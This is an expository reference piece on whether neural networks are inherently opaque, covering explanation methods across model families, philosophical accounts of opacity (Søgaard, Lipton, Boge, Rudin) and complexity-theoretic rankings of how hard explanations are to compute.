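# Whether neural networks are inherently opaque, and how far explanation methods carry across model types

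## Neural networks, other models and what an explanation is

A neural network is a mathematical function whose internal numbers come from training on examples, whereas an ordinary program consists of rules that a person wrote. Neural networks can recognise images, translate, write code and hold conversations. They also have a reputation as black boxes, meaning that they produce answers, often correct, that even the people who built them cannot explain. Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that tries to explain the outputs of neural networks and other machine-learning models. Researchers disagree about whether neural networks are inherently opaque, and about how well a method for explaining one kind of model works on another.

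### A network small enough to read

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a middle layer of two units, and one output, y. Each middle unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the results, and puts zero in place of any negative total:

h₁ = max(0, 1·x₁ − 1·x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −1·x₁ + 1·x₂)

y = 1·h₁ + 1·h₂

With inputs 5 and 3, the first unit gives 2, the second gives 0 because its total is −2, and the output is 2. With inputs 3 and 5, the two units swap values and the output is still 2. The six multipliers are the *weights*, also called parameters, which stay fixed after training. The values h₁ and h₂ are *activations*, which the network computes internally and anew for each input.

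In a real network, the weights are set by training, not by hand. Training starts from random weights, measures the error on some examples, and repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The direction comes from the *gradient*, a list of slopes that shows how a small change in each weight affects the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, remarks that people specify how a model learns, not what it learns.

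A neural network with six weights that computes the distance between two numbers is not a black box, because anyone can see from the weights what it has learned. A large language model does the same sort of arithmetic with billions of weights, and nobody can tell what it has learned just by reading them. Size is the obvious difference, but other differences may also make the larger model harder to understand.

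### What each kind of model passes along

What a model computes between input and output determines which explanation methods can run on it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares what three methods require. Occlusion covers up part of the input and records the change in the output, so it works even on a model that can only be queried through an online service. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one, so it needs access to those gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, to the inputs, so it needs a conventional sequence of layers.

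Linear models have no intermediate steps between input and output. The output is a baseline plus each input times its own coefficient, y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + … + kₙxₙ, so the coefficients are themselves a sort of explanation. However, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) points out that a coefficient stops being a reliable guide to its input's contribution when the inputs are correlated with each other. Generalised additive models replace each coefficient with a learned curve, and a reader can plot the curves one at a time.

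A decision tree is a set of nested if-then tests, and the only information passed from one test to the next is which branch the case took. Ensembles combine many trees. A random forest averages trees grown on different samples of the data, while boosting adds trees in sequence, each fitted to the remaining errors. The output of a tree or an ensemble changes in jumps as the inputs change, so it has no useful gradient.

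Kernel machines, the best known of which is the support vector machine, compare a new case with stored training examples. A similarity function, the kernel, gives one number per stored example, and the output is a weighted sum of those numbers. These models have no layers to trace an output through, although a smooth kernel does provide a gradient. Clustering methods learn from unlabelled data. A common one, k-means, places several centres among the data and assigns each point to the nearest centre. Its output is a group, so explaining why a point was assigned to that group first requires turning group membership into a score.

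The remaining families are all neural networks, and they differ in *architecture*, the arrangement of their operations. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each layer outputs a stack of maps showing where each filter responded, and pooling layers shrink the maps. A recurrent network takes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The LSTM, a long-popular version, adds gates that control how much of the old state is kept. In a graph network, which suits data such as molecules, each node gathers vectors from its neighbours at every layer. Samek and colleagues explain that generic explanation methods do not fit graph networks directly because the table of links between nodes enters the computation at every layer, not only the first.

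The transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Every layer then does two things. Attention moves information between positions: each position has a query, which the layer compares with the keys of other positions, and the better the match, the more of the other position's value goes into the mix. After that a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of the kind written out earlier, transforms each position's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it, and the running total is the *residual stream*. After two layers it holds

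r₂ = r₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where r₀ is the starting vector and a and m are what attention and the MLP added in each layer. Real transformers also rescale the vector between steps. Barez and colleagues leave that out of the sum on the ground that, for a fixed input, it mostly reweights the contributions. Because the total is a plain sum, researchers can ask what each component put into it, and a good deal of recent work on model internals leans on that. Many other networks add in the same way, including the convolutional ResNets that preceded the transformer.

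State-space models such as Mamba are modern recurrent networks. Instead of using attention, they carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next, and the current token influences how much of the state persists. A transformer's computation at token 900 can draw directly on token 3, whereas Mamba's can use only what remains in the state about token 3. Mamba's layers do add their results to a residual stream, so methods that need only the stream can be applied to it, but methods that need attention patterns cannot.

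Mixture-of-experts models are mostly transformers in which a layer has, in place of one MLP, a set of smaller ones (from 8 to 256 or more) and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues warn that altering an activation in one layer may change which experts run in later layers, which makes it harder to isolate the activation's own effect. A diffusion model, which may also contain a transformer, starts with noise and removes it over many steps, passing an entire draft image or text from each step to the next. Many methods built for language models explain the predicted next token, but a diffusion language model fills in several positions at once, so it has no single next token to explain.

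### Two kinds of black box

People use "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that are proprietary, a distinction Rudin (2018) draws in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The main example of the second kind is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors and its formula is a trade secret, but it might be fairly easy to understand if the company published it. Rudin reports that it is no more accurate than a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes.

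A language model with published weights is the reverse case. Anyone can download it, run it and print every activation. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can readily observe and intervene on a network's internal states, which they can't do as easily with a brain. Yet even specialists don't understand the model. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) stresses that the outcome is opaque to experts as well as to users and the people whose data the system handles. Scientists have still made breakthroughs with opaque networks, and *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) starts from the mismatch between this success and philosophers' pessimism about such networks.

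*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophy paper, refers to an older list of sources of opacity that includes secrecy, technical illiteracy and complexity. A court order can end secrecy, and people can overcome technical illiteracy by studying a textbook. Complexity is the harder problem, and it gives the word its useful meaning: a model is *opaque* when experts can inspect it but still do not understand it.

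*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes Søgaard's distinction between *inference-opacity*, where experts cannot say on inspection why the network gives a particular output for a particular input, and *training-opacity*, where they cannot say how the training data produced the network's parameters. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes much the same distinction, using the terms prediction opacity and learning opacity. It notes that the first has its own research field, while the second still lacks a thorough conceptual analysis. A network can have the second kind of opacity without the first. A reader can easily see what the six-weight network computes, but cannot work out from that which training examples, in which order, led to its weights.

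### What counts as an explanation

*Post hoc* explanation analyses a finished model, typically the most accurate one available. A model is *interpretable by design* if restrictions imposed before or during training make the model itself easier to understand. Its designer might allow only a few terms, or require the output to rise whenever a certain input rises. Neural networks can also be interpretable by design, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts the existing attempts into five categories.

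Mumuni and Mumuni take the common view that more accurate models tend to be less interpretable, at least on complex problems. Rudin denies that anyone has to choose between accuracy and interpretability, finding that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones on structured data with meaningful features. Samek and colleagues also deny it, but they would keep the complicated model and explain it afterwards. Test scores can settle Rudin's position, but that of Samek and colleagues depends entirely on whether the explanations are right.

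Explanations also differ in scope. A *global* explanation describes the model as a whole, and a *local* one accounts for a single output. One global technique searches for the input that maximises a class score. Samek and colleagues recount that, for an image classifier's "dumbbell" class, this technique produced pictures of dumbbells with an arm attached, so the class score evidently responded to arms as well. This is useful to know about the model, but it does little to explain the output for one borderline photograph.

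The usual tool for the single photograph is a *feature attribution*, a score for each input saying how much it contributed to one output. In the six-weight network, inputs of 5 and 3 give an output of 2. One method multiplies each input by the slope of the output at that point, which gives scores of +5 and −3 that add up to the output. Another sets each input to zero in turn and records how far the output falls, which gives −1 and −3. The first input's score is now negative because the output would rise to 3 without the 5. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and they disagree even on a function that can be stated in one sentence.

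*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, rather than how convincing it looks. An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without being faithful, and COMPAS is again the standard example. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to explain the program's scores. That model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an explanatory model can use race to reproduce most of the predictions even if COMPAS never uses it. Outsiders cannot check whether COMPAS uses race.

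Rudin goes further, arguing that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. That seems right for substitutes meant to copy a whole model, but it is much less obvious for smaller claims. For example, "Without the 5, the output would have been 3" is exactly true of the six-weight network, even though it leaves most of the network undescribed.

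Explanations of a large model can't be checked against a known correct one. Samek and colleagues point out that experts could write down the correct explanation only if they already understood how the network arrives at its outputs. Researchers therefore use indirect tests such as pixel-flipping, in which they delete inputs in order of claimed importance and record how quickly the output drops.

### Three claims

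Many writers treat neural networks as inherently opaque. Mumuni and Mumuni describe most deep learning methods as "characteristically black box in nature". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that generative AI is "opaque in a way that fundamentally differs from traditional software". That comparison leaves out the rest of machine learning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020) classes support vector machines, random forests and other ensembles as black boxes, along with deep networks. The six-weight network is plainly not a black box. If the claim of inherent opacity is true, it must be about a more specific property than being a neural network.

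A second claim is that methods made for one family of models work on others. Samek and colleagues, writing before Mamba existed, state this broadly, saying that their techniques apply readily to clustering, anomaly detection, kernel machines and deep networks, including LSTMs. Barez and colleagues, surveying a later generation of methods, report that most were developed on transformers. These include sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of learned features, and the search for circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers have since applied several transformer methods to Mamba and to vision-language models, with uneven results.

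Samek and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that fast progress had made "virtually any of these complex models" interpretable to the user, though a few pages earlier they had called the question of producing optimal explanations largely open. Amodei wants interpretability "to mature in time to matter" and worries that AI is advancing faster. How soon that happens depends largely on what counts as mature. A method exists for a new kind of model once someone gets it to run and it produces a plausible picture. Showing that the picture is true of the model is separate work, and it can come much later. For example, saliency maps, which colour an image according to the slope of the output at each pixel, date from 2014 in the form Barez and colleagues describe. The study they cite for the finding that some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters dates from 2018.

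## Which properties make a neural network opaque

Most researchers in explainable AI treat opacity as intrinsic to machine-learning systems. Facchini and Termine call this the "received view" and say it rests on two ideas, that the systems are complex inside and that they are sub-symbolic, which roughly means that they compute with numbers that don't stand for anything a person would name. A model can have either property without the other, so it matters which one makes it opaque. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Søgaard asks which property is enough on its own to make a model opaque.

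Five properties make a neural network opaque. It is large. It is continuous, meaning that it passes along real-valued numbers instead of discrete symbols. It is nonlinear, so its output is not a plain weighted sum of its inputs. It is instrumental, meaning that nobody has assigned a meaning to its internal numbers. Finally, its training is incremental, adjusting the weights one batch of examples at a time, in random order. Søgaard checks each property against two kinds of opacity: inference-opacity, which concerns the model's outputs, and training-opacity, which concerns the origin of its parameters.

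### Adding one property at a time

To find which properties make a neural network opaque, Søgaard takes a model that everyone finds transparent, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. This test applies Mill's method of difference, which identifies a cause by comparing two cases that differ in one respect. Søgaard rejects the more obvious test, removing a property from a network to see whether it becomes transparent, because opacity may have several sources. A book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences will still be hard after an editor shortens the sentences.

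The transparent models are a small decision tree and a small Naive Bayes classifier. Naive Bayes counts how often each feature occurs in each class, then combines the resulting probabilities as if the features were independent. A person can train and run either model by hand.

| Property added | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No | Naive Bayes with a million parameters |
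| Continuity | No | No | Small Naive Bayes, which already computes with probabilities |
| Nonlinearity | No | No | Small decision trees, which are already nonlinear |
| Instrumentality | No | No | A small tree that tests a compound quantity such as mass |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the order of the data provably makes no difference | The perceptron, a one-layer network |

Søgaard argues that size can make even a Naive Bayes model's predictions hard to explain. Of the verdicts, this is the most likely to meet resistance, because every feature in Naive Bayes contributes separately and one could seemingly go through the million parameters one by one. Søgaard uses film reviews as an example. When a short review has four positive words and two negative ones, a person can say that the four outweighed the two. Longer reviews soon have more relevant words than anyone can hold in short-term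 memory. Training remains easy to explain at any size because each parameter is a frequency that anyone can recount from the data.

Continuous quantities do not by themselves make a model opaque. A decision tree that tests whether someone is taller than six feet and older than 15 uses continuous quantities and is still clear. On this argument, then, converting a network's weights to binary values would not make it transparent.

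Nonlinear functions sound worse than they are. The commonest one in neural networks, the ReLU, is the max(0, …) step of the six-weight network, and an income tax with a tax-free allowance has the same shape. Søgaard stacks two threshold functions to show that a reader can still follow them:

f(x) = 3x + 4 if x > 30, otherwise x

g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) > 15, otherwise x

For x up to 15, neither condition holds and the result is x. For x above 15 and up to 30, only the second condition holds and the result is 4x + 3. Above 30, both hold and the result is 4(3x + 4) + 3, or 12x + 19. Inputs of 10, 20 and 40 therefore give 10, 83 and 499. These functions are not quite ReLUs, since the result jumps from 15 to 63 at the lower threshold and a ReLU never jumps, but the argument doesn't depend on this. A longer stack would be harder to trace, and Søgaard attributes this to its length, which is a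 matter of size.

The argument about instrumentality rests on an analogy with physics. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is volume times density, yet people don't generally consider mass an obscure intermediate variable. A hidden unit that combines two inputs is no more complicated. Clustering methods such as k-means also produce unnamed groups, and people usually consider those methods transparent.

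The remaining property is the order of the training data. Even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, because thousands or millions of examples have adjusted each parameter and usually nobody has recorded their order. Some methods that grow decision trees one case at a time have the same problem, but another such method, ID5R, builds the same tree whatever the order, which is why the table has an exception. Training history does not affect inference-opacity. Søgaard imagines a trained network and an untrained one whose random starting weights happen to be identical to the trained network's weights. The two compute the same function and are equally hard to understand.

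On this account, no form of opacity is unique to neural networks. Søgaard lists five other algorithms (online random forests and four kernel methods) that are also large, instrumental and incremental.

### How to measure size

Søgaard counts parameters, but a parameter count can make a network seem more or less opaque than it is. Suppose we make a million copies of the six-weight network that computes the distance between two numbers, give each copy its own pair of numbers, and add up the outputs. The resulting network has six million weights. It is opaque by the film-review standard, because a million differences feed into every output. But an expert who looked at the weights would notice the repetition and could explain in one sentence that the model computes the total distance between two lists.

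Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, discuss a real computation of the same kind. In 1977 Appel and Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Their computer worked through 1,834 graphs for more than a month, and no human can check the whole proof step by step. Duede and Davey still call the program transparent, because the people who wrote it knew exactly what it was doing at each point and how.

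Whether the four colour program counts as opaque depends on the definition. Paul Humphreys, who brought the term "epistemic opacity" into philosophy, was writing about computer simulations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* quotes an early formulation, on which a simulation is opaque because most of its steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification". The four colour program is opaque by that standard, and so are many simulations whose authors wrote every line. Kathleen Creel distinguishes between knowing the algorithm, seeing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run on particular hardware. For the four colour program, the algorithm and the code are both clear. Duede and Davey argue that for a trained network not even the algorithm is known, because it emerged in training, and so nobody can say how the weights carry it out. Both of Søgaard's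 kinds of opacity concern Creel's algorithmic level, where a long computation can still be clear.

Even very small rules can be baffling. The logistic map, a model of population growth, has a single parameter, r, and turns each generation's value x into r·x·(1 − x) for the next. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* gives an example with r = 4, where after ten generations a starting value of 0.51 has become 0.530, while 0.52 has become 0.996. Each step is simple arithmetic, but almost the only way to get the result from the rule is to carry out all ten steps. Mathematicians have a formula that gives the result directly when r = 4, but nobody knows one for most other values. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so a small one could run a long computation of this kind.

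This matters for what Søgaard calls a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. The evidence for it is that the literature contains no example of a small inference-opaque model, which is weak evidence when few people have looked for one. Søgaard also concedes that there is no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity. The logistic map doesn't refute the hypothesis, because it is not a learned model, but it suggests where to look for a counterexample.

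Søgaard's argument also risks circularity. When a long chain of thresholds seems hard to follow, or a hidden unit combines too many inputs, he attributes the difficulty to size. Unless size can be measured independently of how hard the model is to understand, no example could count against the claim. Søgaard admits in a footnote that one architecture may need a million parameters to express what another expresses in a thousand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out a related ambiguity in decision trees, where the number of nodes can grow much faster than the number of tests that any single case goes through.

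A better measure of opacity might be the length of the shortest faithful description that anyone has found. Søgaard makes a similar point when discussing remedies, comparing the explanation of a network to the summary of a book. A one-page summary of a long novel has to leave things out, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. Pruning can remove 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. If opacity depends on description length, a network can become less opaque when someone finds a shorter faithful description, even if its weights don't change.

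### Linear models and readable parts

The philosopher John Zerilli argues that linearity affects how opaque a model is. Zerilli calls a model *fathomable* if a person can take it in all at once, and *intelligible* if a person can at least inspect it piece by piece. On this view, a large linear model is intelligible but not fathomable, and a deep network is neither. Søgaard objects with the example of a small Naive Bayes classifier that reports "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. This added rule makes the model nonlinear, but what the model does is still obvious. Søgaard adds that networks can generally be translated into decision trees, so anyone who calls all networks unintelligible should say the same of trees.

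The counterexample disposes of linearity, but I think Zerilli's distinction survives it.

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* gives random forests, which are not linear, as an example of intelligible models. In such models, each part has a readable meaning. Every test in every tree of a random forest compares an input with a threshold, however many trees there are.

Lipton treats readable parts as one of several notions of transparency. A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns training, for example whether someone can prove that it will always reach a single solution.

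Linear models have an advantage over deep networks only in algorithmic transparency. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, because a person cannot work through its computation in a reasonable time. People disagree about what a reasonable time is, but only within a few orders of magnitude, because human cognition is so limited. Lipton thinks that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list could also be less transparent than a compact neural network. Linear models can lose decomposability too, because they often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of a network that works on nearly raw data, and those inputs may mean little to a reader. Even a coefficient on a plain input can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

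These notions show a gap in the argument about size. A Naive Bayes model with a million parameters is not simulatable, but it is still decomposable, because each parameter is the frequency of a named feature in a named class. A large neural network is neither simulatable nor decomposable. Søgaard's test puts both models in the same category, although an expert can answer many more questions about the Naive Bayes model.

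The analogy with mass has a similar weakness. Physicists had the concept of mass before anyone put it into a decision tree, whereas a hidden unit may combine its inputs in a way that matches no existing concept. Florian Boge, another philosopher, uses this difference to argue that deep networks are unique. Boge separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned, and holds that only deep networks have the second kind. In one of Boge's examples, physicists trained several kinds of classifier on simulated particle collisions, with and without derived quantities that experts had worked out by hand, such as the mass of a decayed particle. Shallow networks and boosted trees depended heavily on the derived quantities, but the deep network gained only a little from them, and the physicists concluded that it had found the same information by itself.

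Søgaard replies that if this opacity is unique to deep networks, it must differ from inference-opacity, which people commonly attribute to kernel machines and stacked ensembles too. That is right, but Søgaard declines to work out the difference, so the reply doesn't show that Boge is wrong. Another of Boge's examples provides a stronger objection. Physicists erased the information about one quantity at a time from the data and measured the classifier's accuracy. In one case it fell to chance only after they had erased both the mass and a quantity related to the particles' angles, which showed them what the network had been using. The procedure doesn't require access to the network's internals, so it would work just as well on boosted trees. The question of what a model has learned arises for any model that can form its own features, and deep networks seem to differ in how many they form.

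### Properties in combination

Someone could accept the whole grid and still hold that networks are opaque because they combine all these properties. Duede and Davey blame a combination of very high dimensionality, nonlinearity, and the partly random way training sets the weights. Søgaard answers that many networks lack at least one of the five properties, since some omit nonlinear functions and others use binary parameters. Small online random forests are both instrumental and incremental but still clear, so those two properties together are not enough to make a model opaque.

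Neither answer covers size and nonlinearity together, but the combination does affect opacity. A network without nonlinear functions is a chain of matrix multiplications, and the matrices can be multiplied together in advance. With ten inputs and one output, a linear network of a billion weights reduces exactly to ten coefficients and a baseline. If there are nonlinear functions between the layers, the matrices can no longer be combined this way. The two networks are the same size and differ only in nonlinearity, as the method of difference requires. Søgaard's tests miss the effect because they add nonlinearity only to small models.

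So size matters when a reader can't compress the model, and nonlinearity is one obstacle to compression. This account is more complicated than the grid, but it doesn't single out neural networks either. A large boosted ensemble is also nonlinear, and no general method reduces it to a few coefficients.

### Why training is hard to explain

Duede and Davey describe the training of networks as transparent. Students in a first machine-learning course often have to program it. This is compatible with training-opacity, because a person can know the rule for updating weights without knowing why a training run produced the particular weights it did.

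Random starting values, like the order of the data, are a source of training-opacity, but they are not among the five candidates. In a footnote, Søgaard says that k-means is training-opaque because its result depends on where the centres happen to start. Ordinary k-means can use all the data at once, so the order of examples does not explain its opacity.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, from June 2026, examines in detail how a network's random starting weights affect its learning. In one experiment, two ways of drawing these weights led to test errors that differed by up to 12 percentage points. For comparison, the error on a standard image-recognition benchmark fell by 13.7 points from 2012 to 2017. In another experiment, the same network learned its task with one way of drawing the weights and failed with another.

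Training also involves feedback. At each step the new value of a weight is

wᵢ(new) = wᵢ − ε · gᵢ(w)

where ε sets the size of the step and gᵢ(w) is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. The slope depends on all the current weights, w, and not only on wᵢ. Every weight therefore influences how the others change, and nobody can tell the story of one weight separately. The data can have surprisingly large effects as well: in a study that the paper cites, a change to a single training image, too slight for a person to see, flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

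Søgaard says that a complete record of training would make the origin of a network's function accessible, but estimates that explaining a network with n parameters and m batches of data means summarising at least m × n² interactions. With a million of each, that is 10¹⁸. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* is more pessimistic, arguing that developers already have full access to training and still don't understand it. It suggests that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because removing the sensitivities in training would change how networks learn. The evidence for irreducibility is weaker than the evidence for the sensitivities themselves, because the experiments show that experts often can't predict what a choice will do before training starts, but not how much they could work out afterwards.

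### Comparison with people

When a network replaces a human decision maker, the human's opacity matters too. Søgaard imagines a doctor whose sleep apnoea patients have all, by coincidence, had bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses a new patient who has bushy eyebrows and shallow breathing at night. She may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her diagnosis, since introspection is unreliable, and she may have forgotten the earlier patients. With a network, an investigator could print every calculation and could have kept a log of the training. Søgaard concludes that networks have obvious advantages over humans in terms of opacity.

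Lipton agrees that humans have none of the three forms of transparency. Human explanations are closer to post hoc explanation, and the process that produces them may differ from the one that produced the decision. Admissions officers, for example, have cited virtues such as leadership or originality for decisions that disguised racial or gender discrimination. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, observes that human minds are often opaque to each other and sometimes to themselves. It treats opacity as a practical trade-off between the value of an output and the effort of following the steps that led to it.

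Søgaard's comparison is mostly about access. Investigators can inspect a network's calculations far more easily than a doctor's, but they can't learn from a printout of a billion numbers why the network made its diagnosis. Their main advantage is that they can experiment on the network, for example by changing the eyebrows in Eric's photograph and running the network again. They can't experiment on Mary's memory of the consultation in this way.

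How much the remaining opacity matters depends on what people want from the model. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a model's complexity is not what limits how much scientists can understand with its help. They often want to understand the phenomenon, and they can independently test hypotheses drawn from the model. A defendant whose risk score affects a prison sentence cannot independently test the score. For that defendant, the relevant alternative may be a short list of rules that predicts equally well, rather than a network or a judge's intuition.

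## How hard explanations are to compute for different models

Disputes about opacity often depend on how much a person can hold in mind, which is hard to settle. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) instead work out how much computation it takes to answer a given question about one of a model's outputs. If the answer takes less computation for one class of models than for another, they count the first class as more interpretable, at least for that question.

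Here, the difficulty of computing an explanation means how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the model. For a model of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer. Complexity theorists sort problems into classes according to this kind of growth. Under the formal definition, linear models are *strictly more interpretable* than neural networks for a given question if answering it for linear models belongs to one complexity class, and answering it for networks is at least as hard as every problem in a second, strictly larger class.

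### Three questions about one output

Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that lets a model accept or reject papers. A rejected author could ask for the smallest revision that would get the paper in. The editor could reply that the model rejects anything over ten pages in a font below 11 points, whatever else the paper contains, or that it accepts only one in 20 papers that don't cite the journal. These exchanges correspond to three precise questions about a model with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output:

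- *Minimum change required*: how few inputs have to change for the output to flip?
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: what is the smallest set of inputs whose present values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are?
- *Counting completions*: with some inputs held at given values, how many ways of filling in the rest give the output 1?

A majority-vote model with three binary inputs outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. At (1,1,0) the output is 1. Changing the first input gives (0,1,0) and an output of 0, so the minimum change is one input. No single input guarantees the output. For example, the first input is also 1 in (1,0,0), where the output is 0. The first two inputs together do guarantee it, so the minimum sufficient reason contains two inputs. For the counting question, if only the first input is fixed at 1, there are four completions and all but (1,0,0) give 1, so the answer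 is three out of four. That would also be the probability of a 1 if the other two inputs were independent coin flips. Real inputs rarely are, and the count includes combinations that may never occur in the data.

With three inputs, anyone can go through all eight cases. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ cases, so a computer needs a shortcut, and whether it has one depends on the form of the model. As a linear model, the majority vote is

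x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2

To find the minimum change, the computer flips the inputs that support the current output, heaviest weight first, until the total crosses the threshold. At (1,1,0), one flip takes the total from 2 to 1. To find the minimum sufficient reason, it keeps the heaviest supporting inputs and sets the others to their least favourable values. Keeping x₁ alone leaves a total of 1, which is too low, but keeping x₁ and x₂ leaves 2. Both procedures only sort and add, so they stay fast with thousands of inputs. In a decision tree, the computer can find the minimum change by working up from the leaves and noting at each test the fewest changes that lead from there to the opposite output.

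### The ranking

Barceló and colleagues compare linear models, multilayer perceptrons (plain layered networks with ReLU units) and a family that includes decision trees, in which branches may merge but no path tests the same input twice. The table also covers checking a proposed sufficient reason, which is simpler than finding the smallest one.

| Question | Linear models | Tree-based models | Neural networks |
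|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

*P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial, such as n² or n³. *NP* contains yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one is slow. The minimum-change problem for a network is in NP because anyone can make the proposed changes and run the network again. *coNP* contains yes-or-no problems in which a counterexample is quick to check. For example, a single completion with the wrong output proves that a set of inputs is not a sufficient reason. *Σ₂ᵖ* contains problems in which checking a proposed solution, such as a set of inputs, can itself require solving a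 coNP problem. *#P* contains problems of counting solutions, and complexity theorists widely believe it to be harder than the other classes. A *complete* problem is as hard as anything in its class, so a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for the whole class.

Explanations are hard to compute for neural networks because a network can encode any logical formula. On binary inputs, a unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is an AND gate, and one that computes max(0, 1 − x) is a NOT gate. Suppose a network encodes a formula that is false when every input is 0. Deciding whether any set of changes to that input flips the output is then the same as deciding whether the formula has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is NP-complete.

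The ranking depends on unproved assumptions. Most of the gaps in the table exist only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. The gap between trees and networks on minimum sufficient reasons requires the stronger assumption that NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ. Researchers widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has derived the second from the first.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models than for trees, while counting is easier for trees. A reader can find a sufficient reason in a decision tree by following the path that the case took, but if the path tests 12 inputs, perhaps four of them would have been enough, and finding the smallest set is NP-complete. Counting is hard for linear models because it resembles counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. This is hard only when the weights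 are large numbers. In a majority vote every weight is 1, so a computer can tally how many ways there are to reach each total. Linear models and networks have the same rating in the bottom row, but Barceló and colleagues also show that a fast method can approximate the count for any linear model, whereas on standard assumptions no such method exists for networks.

The difficulty of computing an explanation is measured relative to the size of the model, and the same function can be small in one form and enormous in another. A majority vote over 101 inputs takes 101 weights and a threshold as a linear model. As a decision tree it needs more than 10²⁹ leaves, which is too many to write down, so a fast method for explaining decision trees doesn't help. A diagram whose branches can merge needs only 2,601 tests.

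The table also can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because its results already hold for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues compare them using parameterised complexity, a way of analysing whether a problem becomes manageable when one quantity, such as the number of allowed changes, is small. They show that the minimum change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided that the weights don't have too many digits. This result assumes that no two complexity classes in the W(Maj) hierarchy are equal. The layer counts are far apart because the proof is loose, and it doesn't establish whether the problem is harder for 12 layers than for 6.

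### Hard classes with easy members

The six-weight network from the start of this reference belongs to the hardest class in the table, but anyone can answer all three questions about it in seconds. On binary inputs, it outputs 1 exactly when the two inputs differ. The theorems concern worst cases. They imply that no fast method works for every network, but the networks on which a method fails may encode logic puzzles of a kind that training on photographs or text never produces. However, nobody has shown that trained networks are easy to explain. Barceló and colleagues would like future work to identify the features that make a model hard to explain in practice.

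The theorems also concern exact answers. A rejected author might be happy with a list of five revisions when four would have been enough. Although finding the minimum is hard, there could still be a quick method that usually comes close.

An explanation can be fast to compute and still be hard for a person to understand. Lipton pointed out that nobody can work through a linear model with thousands of inputs, yet linear models have fast methods for three of the four questions at any size. A computer would find the minimum sufficient reason for one output almost instantly, but that reason might consist of 3,000 inputs, which would not help the person who asked. Barceló and colleagues offer their notion of interpretability as a test of whether common beliefs about interpretable models have a formal counterpart, without claiming that it is the right notion. Their table suggests that the belief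 about networks does have one.

### Ensembles and additive models

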